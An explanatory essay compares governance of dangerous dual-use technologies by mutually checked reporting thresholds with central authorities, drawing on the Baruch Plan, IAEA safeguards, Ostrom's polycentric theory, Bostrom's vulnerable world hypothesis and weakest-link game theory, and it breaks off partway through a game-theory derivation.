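# Governing Dangerous Dual-Use Technology by Agreed Reporting Thresholds

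## What is governance by agreed reporting thresholds?

Governance by agreed reporting thresholds lets rivals manage a dangerous technology without putting anyone in charge of them. They choose something they can measure, such as kilograms of a material or the output of a plant, and agree on a level at which each must tell the others what it has. They then check one another's reports and decide for themselves what to do about a party that lies or breaks a promise. The main alternative is a central authority, a single body with the power to make rules, inspect all parties and enforce compliance. The best-known dispute between the two approaches dates from 1946, when the United States proposed a central authority for atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused.

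### Dual-use technology and catastrophic risk

A dual-use technology serves civilian purposes but can also cause serious harm. Uranium, for example, can fuel a power station or a bomb. Official definitions vary in scope, as Harris, Acton and Lin show in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The European Commission counts goods and software with both civil and military uses. The US National Academy of Sciences, writing about biology in 2004, meant techniques that can help people but can also be misused for bioterrorism. A group at the University of Maryland also included well-intentioned research that causes harm by accident. The Maryland definition suits this subject best because a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can kill as many people as one released deliberately.

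A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large that a society, or humanity as a whole, might not recover from it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites a standard volume on such risks that highlights nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nanotechnology. Regulators of cars or medicines can tighten the rules after an accident, but regulators of catastrophic risks may not get a second chance, so they need a warning before the harm occurs. A complete ban would provide the simplest warning, because any activity would be a violation, but it would also give up the technology's benefits. The planners of the 1940s rejected a ban on nuclear technology for this reason. Anyone who wants to keep the benefits has to draw a line between the amounts or activities that are tolerable and those that are not.

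### Rule-making, checking and enforcement

Governing a technology involves making rules, checking whether the parties follow them, and acting against those that do not. One central body can perform each function, or many bodies can share it, and most real regimes mix the two arrangements.

Nuclear energy is a good example. States negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and most of those that joined promised not to make nuclear weapons. A central body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), does most of the checking. It inspects and audits civilian nuclear material under a system called safeguards, and in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 190 states. But the IAEA has no power to punish anyone. *Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) describes it as only the verifying agency, and the peaceful use of nuclear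 energy rests mainly on each state's commitment. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) on Iran's nuclear programme referred to international measures "back in effect". These were UN Security Council resolutions, which states themselves have to carry out.

Biology has a different mixture of shared rules and national enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention sets a common rule against biological weapons, but Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, finds no international oversight of what states do with the relevant materials. Negotiators tried and failed to add a system for checking compliance, partly because American biotechnology and drug companies opposed inspections of their sites. States therefore police their own laboratories under their own laws. Members of the Australia Group, a smaller club of states, each run their own export controls, using common lists of more than 125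 pathogens and toxins.

A regime of reporting thresholds can likewise employ shared inspectors or a common secretariat, but it has no body that can command the parties. This arrangement is usually called polycentric governance, in which several independent decision-makers adjust to one another under some shared rules. Its defenders like that no single mistaken or captured authority can bring down the whole system, while its critics reply that everyone's safety may then depend on the least careful party.

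### Reporting thresholds, limits and conditional thresholds

People often use the word "threshold" for three different things.

A *reporting threshold* is a level above which a party to an agreement must report to the others. Crossing the threshold is lawful, but failing to report it is a violation. For example, a traveller may bring €10,000 or more in cash into the European Union but must declare it.

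A *limit* is a level that a party promises not to exceed. A party that exceeds it breaks the promise, even if it reports doing so.

A *conditional threshold* is a level that a party may exceed only after showing that stated safeguards are in place. For example, a driver may take a heavy lorry on the road only after passing a further test.

An agreement can contain all three, at different levels. The *buffer* is the gap between the level that parties must report and the level they consider dangerous or forbid. It is meant to ensure that other parties learn about a build-up while they can still respond.

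Reporting thresholds work only if the danger grows with something people can count, as Harris's comparison of technologies suggests. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and only about fifteen countries had plants to make them when Harris wrote. Cyber weapons need no special material or facility and run on computers that number in the billions, so there is no obvious quantity to report.

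### A regime step by step

In a hypothetical case, three rival states, Arvia, Belmark and Corland, all make a compound that farmers need for pesticides and that a factory could turn into a nerve agent. No government trusts the other two, and none will accept a world chemical authority on its soil.

The three governments set the threshold in tonnes of the compound in store, added up for each country. Factories are easy to count from a satellite, but their number is a poor guide to the danger because one large plant can outproduce ten small ones. If stocks were counted by depot, a state could spread 60 tonnes over four depots of 15 tonnes each and never reach a reporting threshold of 20 tonnes.

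**Setting a level.** Chemists from all three states estimate that an attack on a large city would take about 100 tonnes. The governments set the reporting threshold at 20 tonnes, a conditional threshold at 40 tonnes and a limit at 60 tonnes. A state that wants to hold more than 40 tonnes must first show the other two a guarded store and a working inventory system. The buffer between the reporting threshold and the amount needed for an attack is 80 tonnes. It is easier to judge this buffer as a length of time. A state that makes 40 tonnes a year and keeps all of it needs two years to get from 20 tonnes to 100.

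**Declaring.** At the end of the year Corland holds 24 tonnes, which is above the 20-tonne threshold, so it sends the others a declaration. This is a formal report of how much it holds, the names of the two depots where it is stored, and its figures for production, sales and use.

Arvia and Belmark first calculate how much Corland should have. Corland started the year with 15 tonnes, made 40, sold 22 and used 5, so it should have 28 tonnes, but four are missing. Arvia and Belmark then compare Corland's sales with the buyers' customs records, study satellite pictures of the depots and send a joint team to weigh a sample of drums. Gathering and judging this evidence is called verification. It has a margin of error, which for the team's total is about one tonne.

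**Discussing doubts.** The missing four tonnes might mean theft, a hidden store or bad bookkeeping. The agreement provides for a private meeting before anyone makes an accusation. Corland explains that it burned a spoiled batch of 3.5 tonnes and shows the incinerator's records. The remaining half tonne is within the margin of error, so the others drop the matter.

**Responding.** If Corland had refused to explain, no court or police force would have stepped in, so Arvia and Belmark would have had to act themselves. They might have asked for another visit, then stopped selling Corland the ingredients, and in the worst case left the agreement and built up their own stocks. It helps to agree on these steps in advance and match them to the amount involved, because a threat to end the agreement over four tonnes is hard to believe and a letter of protest over forty would deter nobody.

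**Revising.** Some years later a chemist finds a process that needs half as much of the compound. The dangerous amount drops to 50 tonnes, below the old limit of 60, so a state could comply with the agreement and still hold enough for an attack. The warning time from the 20-tonne reporting threshold shrinks from two years to nine months. The governments negotiate again and cut the limit to 30 tonnes and the reporting threshold to 10, which raises the warning time to a year. A state with 45 tonnes in store loses more from this change than a state with eight.

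Doubts in real cases can take longer to settle than Corland's. In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors visited three places in Iran that the government had not declared and found man-made uranium particles at each. Years later, the agency was still asking Iran to explain the particles.

### The Baruch Plan: a central authority that never came about

American officials considered something like the three-state regime at the start of the atomic age, but the experts they consulted thought it hopeless. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation. About seven weeks later they delivered *A Report on the International Control of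 Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The consultants started from the most common idea at the time, which was that nations would promise not to build bombs, go on running their own mines and reactors, and admit international inspectors. The consultants unanimously concluded that this offered no prospect of security. Much of the work needed to produce nuclear power is also needed to make a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge the purpose of work that looked the same either way. Barnard and colleagues estimated that guarding against diversion at a single uranium-enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors. They doubted that able people would want such dreary work, or that citizens of any country would put up with foreigners questioning them. They also thought inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people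 they were meant to catch. They considered rivalry the worst problem, because a nation that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the plants that enriched uranium and the reactors that made plutonium, and it would conduct all research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work and running research reactors below a set power level. This power limit was a threshold within a plan for central control. The consultants thought that even a dozen reactors below it in one country would make too little material for a bomb.

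*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that this would make violations easier to detect. Any mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority's control would be illegal whatever its owner intended, and it is far easier to spot an operation that should not exist than to catch a lawful one doing something unlawful. The Authority would also spread its plants among nations, so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

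The line between safe and dangerous work was less secure than the consultants hoped. They relied on "denatured" uranium and plutonium, which were supposed to be unusable in bombs but still usable in reactors. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such denaturing is not technically possible. The consultants had warned, however, that the line would move and that the Authority must keep re-examining it.

Even this plan was not fully centralized. The Authority would make detailed rules and check compliance, but other nations, "alone or in concert", would have to act on any danger signal. Bernard Baruch, the financier chosen by President Truman to present the American proposal, wanted stronger enforcement. In his speech of 14 June 1946 to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and insisted that no great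 power should be able to veto it. He thought a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. He also left more of the mining and refining to private industry than the consultants had wanted.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the American plan's order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. On 14 February 1947, at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he laid out the Soviet objections that the American plan would protect one country's monopoly, put off the ban indefinitely, let an international body own and manage atomic plants, and remove the great powers' veto over sanctions.

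The complaint about timing had merit. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, while an early survey would reveal the uranium resources that the Soviet Union kept secret. As Zaidi and Dafoe observe, the Americans could have learned what they wanted from the survey and then walked away with little to lose. Inspections might also have shown an enemy where to bomb. The quarrel over the veto mattered less than either side claimed. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, remarked that if a nation broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, with or without a vote.

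The two governments had moved closer on inspection than their speeches suggest. Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. He probably didn't expect anything to come of it. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

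Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy, though they have much less evidence from the Soviet side than from the American. Their main reason is a conflict between transparency and security. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. A system of mutual declarations faces the same conflict, so the plan's failure does not show that a looser agreement would have succeeded in 1946.

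The nuclear agreements that states did accept, from the late 1950s onwards, left mines and reactors under national control. Governments declare their nuclear material, and an IAEA guide says these declarations "form the basis for IAEA verification activities". *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept* (Larrimore, 2012) traces the stated aim, "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of material, which combines an amount with a warning time much as the three imaginary states did. The IAEA compares its role to that of an international auditor, whose findings reduce distrust and whose visits deter cheating by raising the risk of early discovery. By June 2025, it had such agreements in force with 191 states. This system is close to the one that Lilienthal's consultants had dismissed. It was easier to agree on in one important respect, because the five states that already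 had nuclear weapons kept them under the NPT, so nobody had to settle when the last bombs would go, the issue that had deadlocked Baruch and Gromyko.

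## Are many centres of authority better than one when the risk is catastrophic?

The nuclear system that states eventually accepted has many centres of authority. Diplomats arrived at it by bargaining, without a theory of why it should work. A theory existed by the 1960s, but it came from the study of American cities, and most of the evidence for it concerns police departments, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. It is debatable how much of the theory applies to technologies that could kill millions of people.

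### City governments, fisheries and forests

In the 1950s many scholars thought that American metropolitan areas had too many governments. Cities, counties and special districts overlapped, and reformers wanted to merge them into one body for each region. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) introduced the concept of polycentricity to describe this arrangement. It argued that the separate governments could work as a coherent system if they competed, signed contracts and had some way to settle disputes, and that nobody should call the arrangement a failure in a particular area before studying how it performed there.

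The same article limits the argument by noting that a government can control a problem only if its boundaries include the problem's causes. Pasadena suffered severe smog but covered too small a part of the Los Angeles region to clear its own air. County-wide districts took over, and when they also proved too small, the state of California took on a growing share of the work. A virus crosses borders more easily than smog, so the theory itself implies that some dangers call for a larger authority.

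Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist and Vincent Ostrom's wife, spent decades testing the idea. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) recalls comparing police departments that served similar neighbourhoods. Her team never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in the same metropolitan area at serving citizens directly. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, departments rarely duplicated a service for the same people. She still saw a role for large units, which can deal with local tyrants and people who refuse to contribute, and can pay for expensive research.

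Her better-known work concerns common-pool resources such as fishing grounds, which many people can use but where every fish one boat lands leaves one fewer for the others. The standard theory predicted that users would ruin such a resource unless an outside authority stopped them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she drew eight design principles from communities that had governed themselves successfully for a long time.

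Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested the principles in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They gathered 91 studies containing 77 detailed cases, and split three of the principles into two parts each. For each case, they recorded whether the community followed a principle and whether it managed its resource successfully. A case supports a principle if the community followed it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. The table gives the counts. The totals differ because many case reports did not mention every principle.

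| Design principle | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Everyone knows who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 29 | 13 |
| 2a. Rules on use fit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them | 36 | 13 |
| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
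| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to users | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| 7. Outside governments let users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Small groups nest within larger ones | 34 | 17 |

Monitors who answer to the users have the best record. Of the 28 communities that had them, 27 succeeded, while eight of the ten without them failed. This is encouraging for rivals who plan to check one another. Nesting, the principle that matters most for anyone who hopes to build from local arrangements up to a global one, has the weakest record and is the only principle that missed the usual 5% level of statistical significance.

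These figures show that the principles and success tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other. Cox and colleagues mention a study of 95 Indian forests in which those with hired guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards after the forest was already in trouble. The reviewers also worked at Ostrom's university, although they tried to limit bias by deferring to the original researchers' judgements.

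Elinor Ostrom applied the argument to a global problem in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), a paper for the World Bank. She thought it unreasonable to wait for a single worldwide treaty. Millions of households, firms and cities produce greenhouse gases, and many emissions cuts bring local benefits such as lower fuel bills or cleaner air. Governments that try different policies can learn from one another's results. People also cooperate more readily when they trust that others are doing their share, and that trust is hard to build between strangers who live far apart.

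She also gave examples of large authorities making mistakes. Canada's fisheries department trusted a flawed model of the northern cod over the warnings of local fishers, and the stock collapsed in 1992. Buyers in an international scheme for trading emission credits paid more than €4.7 billion for cuts in one industrial gas that would have cost about €100 million to make directly.

In *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, Cole (2015) credits Elinor Ostrom with leading the way for scholars who turned to smaller-scale policies when global talks stalled. But she never proposed doing without global agreement. In her 2010 article, she called global efforts a necessary part of the long-term solution, and in her World Bank paper she conceded that small commons are much easier to govern than global ones.

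### Why a fishery is a poor model for a weapon

If one boat lands too many fish, the village loses part of a season's catch. The neighbours will probably notice, because they work the same water, and a small fine may bring the owner back into line. A community can survive years of such lapses while it improves its rules. Ostrom relied on this when she wrote that any policy can produce errors and that nobody learns without trial and error, but the first error with a contagious weapon may be catastrophic.

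Climate change is closer to the fishery because each tonne of greenhouse gas adds a little to the harm. If 95 of 100 equal emitters cut their emissions, the world gets about 95% of the benefit. But if 95 of 100 laboratories contain a lethal virus, the other five can still start a pandemic.

Rival states also lack much of what helps villagers cooperate. Fishers who wreck their fishing ground lose their livelihood, but a government that secretly builds a weapon may expect to gain from it. Farmers on a shared canal can see who is taking water, while weapons programmes are hidden. No court has the kind of authority over a nuclear power that villagers can often turn to. In New Mexico, for example, irrigation communities still share water under agreements they reached in territorial courts more than a century ago.

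Some of the principles have counterparts in arms control. Arvia, Belmark and Corland, the three imaginary chemical producers, had a clear list of members, inspectors who answered to the parties and penalties that matched the offence. The evidence from villages is a reason to include such features in a treaty, but we cannot infer from it how often they would restrain armed rivals.

### The vulnerable world argument

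The best-known case for much stronger powers of control is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

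It is lucky that the material for a nuclear bomb is difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. No government could then have rid the world of those materials, and anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city.

His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that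 lasts over a decade.

The danger of an easily made bomb comes from individuals. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, or over 8,000 people today. To stop them, governments would have to watch everybody, and he sketches a system in which each citizen wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He estimates that the system would take less than 1% of world output if it cost $140 per person a year.

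In another of his cases, the danger comes from states. If whoever strikes first wins, each state has a reason to strike, although all of them would prefer that nobody did. His answer is a global institution that can ban the weapon and inspect wherever it needs to. Some technologies would call for both remedies. If a single malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions, he argues, the world could not accept even one state that failed to police its own citizens.

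Reporting thresholds suit the danger from states much better than the danger from individuals, because a government can declare its factories but a terrorist will not report anything. A world authority would face a similar difficulty, because it would still need officers in every town or governments willing to supply them.

Bostrom says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but he leaves open whether it is true and gives no overall verdict on world government. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The nuclear record offers some support for both views. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite the absence of a world government to prevent it. But decades of negotiation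 produced only limited disarmament, even though both superpowers recognized the danger of annihilation during the Cold War.

### The weakest link

Economists call a problem that can be solved only if every state complies a weakest-link problem. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) imagines a low, round island divided into wedges, where each owner builds the sea wall along one wedge. Everyone is only as safe as the lowest wall, because that is where the sea comes in during a storm. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the idea to smallpox eradication, which had to succeed in every country because one remaining outbreak could have spread the disease again.

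Full compliance becomes less likely as the number of actors grows. If each of *n* actors complies with probability *p*, and their choices are independent, the probability that all of them comply is *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 0.99, this is 0.95 for five actors but 0.37 for 100, so at least one violation in the larger group is more likely than not. To bring 100 actors up to 0.95, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.9995.

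Adding years lowers the chance of full compliance just as adding actors does. If each of five actors has a 0.99 chance of complying in a given year, the chance that they go twenty years without a violation is only 0.37.

This calculation overstates the danger in some ways because it treats the actors' choices as independent. A war scare or a change in technology may tempt several of them at once, and one actor's cheating may provoke another's. When failures cluster, the group is more likely to avoid any failure than the formula implies, but the failures that do occur will be larger.

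A buffer also lets the other parties discover and stop a violation before anyone comes to harm. If they stop nine violations in ten, each actor's chance of a dangerous failure drops from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of avoiding any such failure then rises to 99.5% for five actors and 90% for 100.

Having many centres makes restraint harder, because every one of them must hold back, but it makes detection easier, because only one needs to spot the danger. If each of five states has an even chance of spotting a hidden factory, and they search independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 97%. The advantage shrinks if they all rely on the same satellite pictures or the same informant. The safest combination is to have few actors who could cause the disaster and many watching them.

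Hirshleifer was more optimistic than the phrase "weakest link" suggests. An owner who neglects a stretch of wall floods too, and a neighbour's higher wall cannot make up for it, so nobody gains by leaving the work to others. Owners with similar stakes will build adequate walls if each expects the rest to do so. Problems arise when an owner is too poor to build or does not care. Richer neighbours can pay for a poor owner's wall, as rich countries helped to pay for smallpox vaccination in poor ones, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Payment is much less useful when an owner wants the island to flood.

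A central authority improves the odds only if it can make careless operators comply or take over their work. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have replaced many operators with one. A single operator that is 99% reliable is safer than five independent operators with the same reliability. But if the single operator fails, there may be no one else with the knowledge or power to correct the failure.

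### The unilateralist's curse

Having many independent decision-makers is a risk even when they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on personal judgement alone, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, because only one of them has to overrate its value.

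Suppose that publishing the recipe for a more contagious virus would do more harm than good, but each laboratory that knows the recipe has a 10% chance of concluding the opposite. If the laboratories judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 41% with five laboratories and 88% with twenty. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to auctions, in which the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

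Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. People might pool their evidence and talk before anyone acts. They might each discount their own enthusiasm, since the person most eager to go ahead has probably made the largest mistake. Or they might defer to the group's decision, or to an established institution, even when they privately disagree. These approaches don't require a world government. A duty to report planned experiments above some level of danger would at least start the discussion before anyone took an irreversible step.

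Giving everyone a veto creates the reverse problem. If five members of a council must all approve a useful safety measure, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the council will block the measure 41% of the time. A central body that needs unanimity can therefore be as unreliable as five agents acting alone, although it errs towards doing nothing. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without general consent. This view is reasonable for ordinary invention, where a lone dissenter may benefit everyone and most mistakes do little harm, but it is much less convincing when a mistake can't be undone.

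### Choke points

In the weakest-link calculation, reducing the number of capable actors may achieve more than making each one more reliable. Cutting the number from 100 to five raises the chance that all of them comply from 0.37 to 0.95, even if none becomes more reliable. Governments can reduce the number if the technology has a choke point, meaning a material, machine or supplier that anyone who wants the dangerous capability must use.

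Fissile material is the classic example of a choke point. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. He partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts, but these were easier to carry out because fissile material is so hard to make. For biology, he suggests creating a choke point on purpose by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

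Choke points make a polycentric agreement easier to reach and safer, because fewer parties have to bargain and each can watch the others more closely. But whoever controls a scarce input gains power over everyone who needs it, and those without control have a reason to develop their own supply. A new process may also bypass the choke point, just as the chemist in the three-state example halved the amount of compound that an attack required. Governments that rely on a choke point need to keep checking that it still exists.

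### Tyranny and decentralized defence

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world authority strong enough to remove the weakest link might itself become the catastrophe. Totalitarian regimes in the twentieth century softened or collapsed partly because their leaders died and the successors lost faith in the system, and partly because people could see richer and freer countries abroad. People under a world government would have no other countries to compare it with, and the government would have no foreign enemies to fear.

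Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remains. These guesses are not based on a data set, but they show how much protection he expects from the existence of other countries.

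Bostrom accepts part of the objection. He describes world government as a possible "single point of failure", because if a harmful ideology took hold there, people might never again be able to try an alternative. He also expects that people would find such a distant government less legitimate and that it might come to serve the public interest less well.

The risk that a central authority becomes oppressive depends on its powers. An inspectorate with a laboratory and no soldiers is unlikely to oppress anyone. An authority that could stop a great power from building a forbidden weapon would need something close to a great power's strength, and Bostrom mentions that it might keep its own nuclear arsenal as a deterrent. An authority that strong would need safeguards that nobody has yet tested on a world scale, but a weaker one could not discipline its most dangerous members.

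Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposes to escape this dilemma by making attacks less damaging. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he calls his programme "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defence and decentralization. It would speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and more secure software. He points to Switzerland, where mountains have long made invasion difficult and helped a country of self-governing cantons survive.

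On Hirshleifer's island, Buterin would raise the houses above the flood so that the lowest stretch of wall matters less. This kind of defence works well against a virus that spreads through stale air but does little against a nuclear explosion. Even good defences can take years to install, while an attacker may need only days.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin himself suggested a central control on AI chips in case legal liability for harm from AI proved too weak. The chips used for large-scale AI would stop working unless three international bodies signed a fresh authorization every week. The signatures would cover all the chips or none, so the bodies could not switch off one country's machines and spare another's. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. The design centralizes the power to shut down the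 chips but divides control of that power among the three bodies.

### Speed, brittleness, participation and forum shopping

Existing international bodies give more practical evidence than the hypothetical authority considered so far. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the history of these bodies to compare one centre with many. They define a centralized regime as one umbrella organization for an issue, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is far weaker than the authority Baruch wanted.

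Smaller and less formal groups tend to act faster. Nineteen countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months to negotiate a 38% cut in the round of talks that began in 1986. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force, and a technology may change form in that time. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations to be especially slow when a few states have much more at stake in a technology than the others, or know much more about it, and both are true of AI.

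Central bodies can also be brittle, because they offer lobbyists a single target and are hard to change once established. The paper cites undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. It argues that a decentralized system fails only if all of its institutions fail at the same time. This is true when the institutions can stand in for one another, as several inspectorates might, but not when each is responsible for its own territory, because one bad regulator is then enough for the system to fail. Having many institutions does not always make capture harder either, since powerful states can afford to send representatives to every meeting and weak ones cannot.

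The evidence on whether a single central body increases participation is mixed. One organization spares small countries from attending dozens of meetings and reporting to each body separately. But a central body with demanding rules may deter the states whose membership matters most. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left most targets without legal force so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The agreement gained wide membership but imposed weak obligations, and the United States later left anyway. A great power that refuses a complete package might still accept two or three smaller agreements.

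Where there are several institutions, governments can also go "forum shopping", taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them what they want. Rich countries moved the issue of patents and copyright from a UN trade body to a specialized agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer countries. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when they left a slow UN process and obtained a separate treaty banning the weapons. With a dangerous technology, a state could choose the body with the loosest thresholds and still claim to be under international supervision.

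Separate institutions may also work against each other. From 1987 the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct the conflict. But institutions can also combine without anyone imposing a plan. Many regional and bilateral trade agreements merged into the WTO, although this also took decades.

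Cihon and colleagues conclude that design details matter more than the number of institutions, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than a fragmented system. They add that the real obstacle may be disagreement among great powers, which a new organization would inherit. Their cases come mainly from trade and the environment, where governments had decades to correct mistakes. A catastrophic technology may allow much less time, so slow negotiation or a careless member could do more harm.

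### Conditions that favour each design

Many centres of authority are better than one when only a few actors can cause a catastrophe and each can see roughly what the others are doing. The build-up must also be slow enough for the others to respond, and no party can be strong enough to ignore the rest. Uranium enrichment comes fairly close to meeting these conditions because it needs special plants and takes time. Many centres are also better when the parties do not trust any central body with the power to coerce them, as the Soviet Union did not in 1946.

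The case for a central authority is stronger when many actors hold the dangerous capability and one failure could do its damage before anyone else could react. It is strongest if the careless members lack money or skill, because the authority can supply both without an army. If members are determined to cheat, the authority needs force, and Caplan's worry applies. Members can reduce that danger by giving the authority a narrow task, spreading control over its most drastic powers, and ending its mandate on a set date unless they renew it.

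Checking compliance is easier to centralize than punishing violations, but the chemical and biological weapons treaties have very different resources for it. Rhodes and Kemp (2024) report in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* that the chemical treaty has an organization of about 500 people with a yearly budget of around €70 million, and that inspections are among its main tasks. The biological treaty has only a three-person support unit. States could give the biological treaty a serious inspectorate without letting it command anyone, although inspectorates have failures of their own.

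Biology may also be the field where conditions change fastest. As long as a few companies make most of the world's synthetic DNA, a handful of governments can supervise them and share what they learn. If cheap DNA-making machines spread to thousands of laboratories, an agreement between governments will protect people only if each government also knows who owns the machines in its territory.

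## Why would rivals keep an agreement that no authority enforces?

Rivals may keep an agreement without an enforcer if each expects to lose more from the agreement's collapse than it could gain by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to calculate when this is true. The calculation is encouraging for ordinary technologies, but much less so for one that would let the first cheater win outright. Economists and political scientists have also studied how people handle a similar problem in laboratory experiments, paying participants according to how well they did.

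### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Arvia and Belmark, two of the three imaginary chemical producers, have promised each other to keep their stocks below a limit. Each must decide whether to comply without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, with Arvia's payoff first.

| | Belmark complies | Belmark cheats |
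|---|---|---|
| **Arvia complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Arvia cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Belmark complies, Arvia gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If Belmark cheats, Arvia gets 1 by cheating and nothing by complying. Arvia therefore does better by cheating whatever Belmark does, and the same is true for Belmark. Both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had complied. Exchanging promises beforehand does not change this, because each still gains by cheating.

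A central authority could solve the problem by fining a state 3 points each time it cheats. Cheating on a neighbour who complied would then be worth 2, which is less than the 3 from complying. Without an authority, the obvious substitute is a future penalty. Arvia and Belmark will still be neighbours next year, and a state that cheats now may lose the benefits of the agreement in every year that follows.

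### Working out how much detection is enough

Let *R* be the payoff per period when everyone complies, *T* the payoff from cheating while the others comply, and *P* the payoff per period after the agreement collapses. In the table these are 3, 5 and 1. Let *q* be the chance that the others detect cheating in any one period.

The last quantity, *d*, is the weight a party gives to the next period compared with the present one. It depends on how much the party cares about the future and how likely it thinks the relationship is to last. A government that values next year at 95% of this year, and sees a 5% chance that the relationship will end for some unrelated reason, has a *d* of about 0.9.

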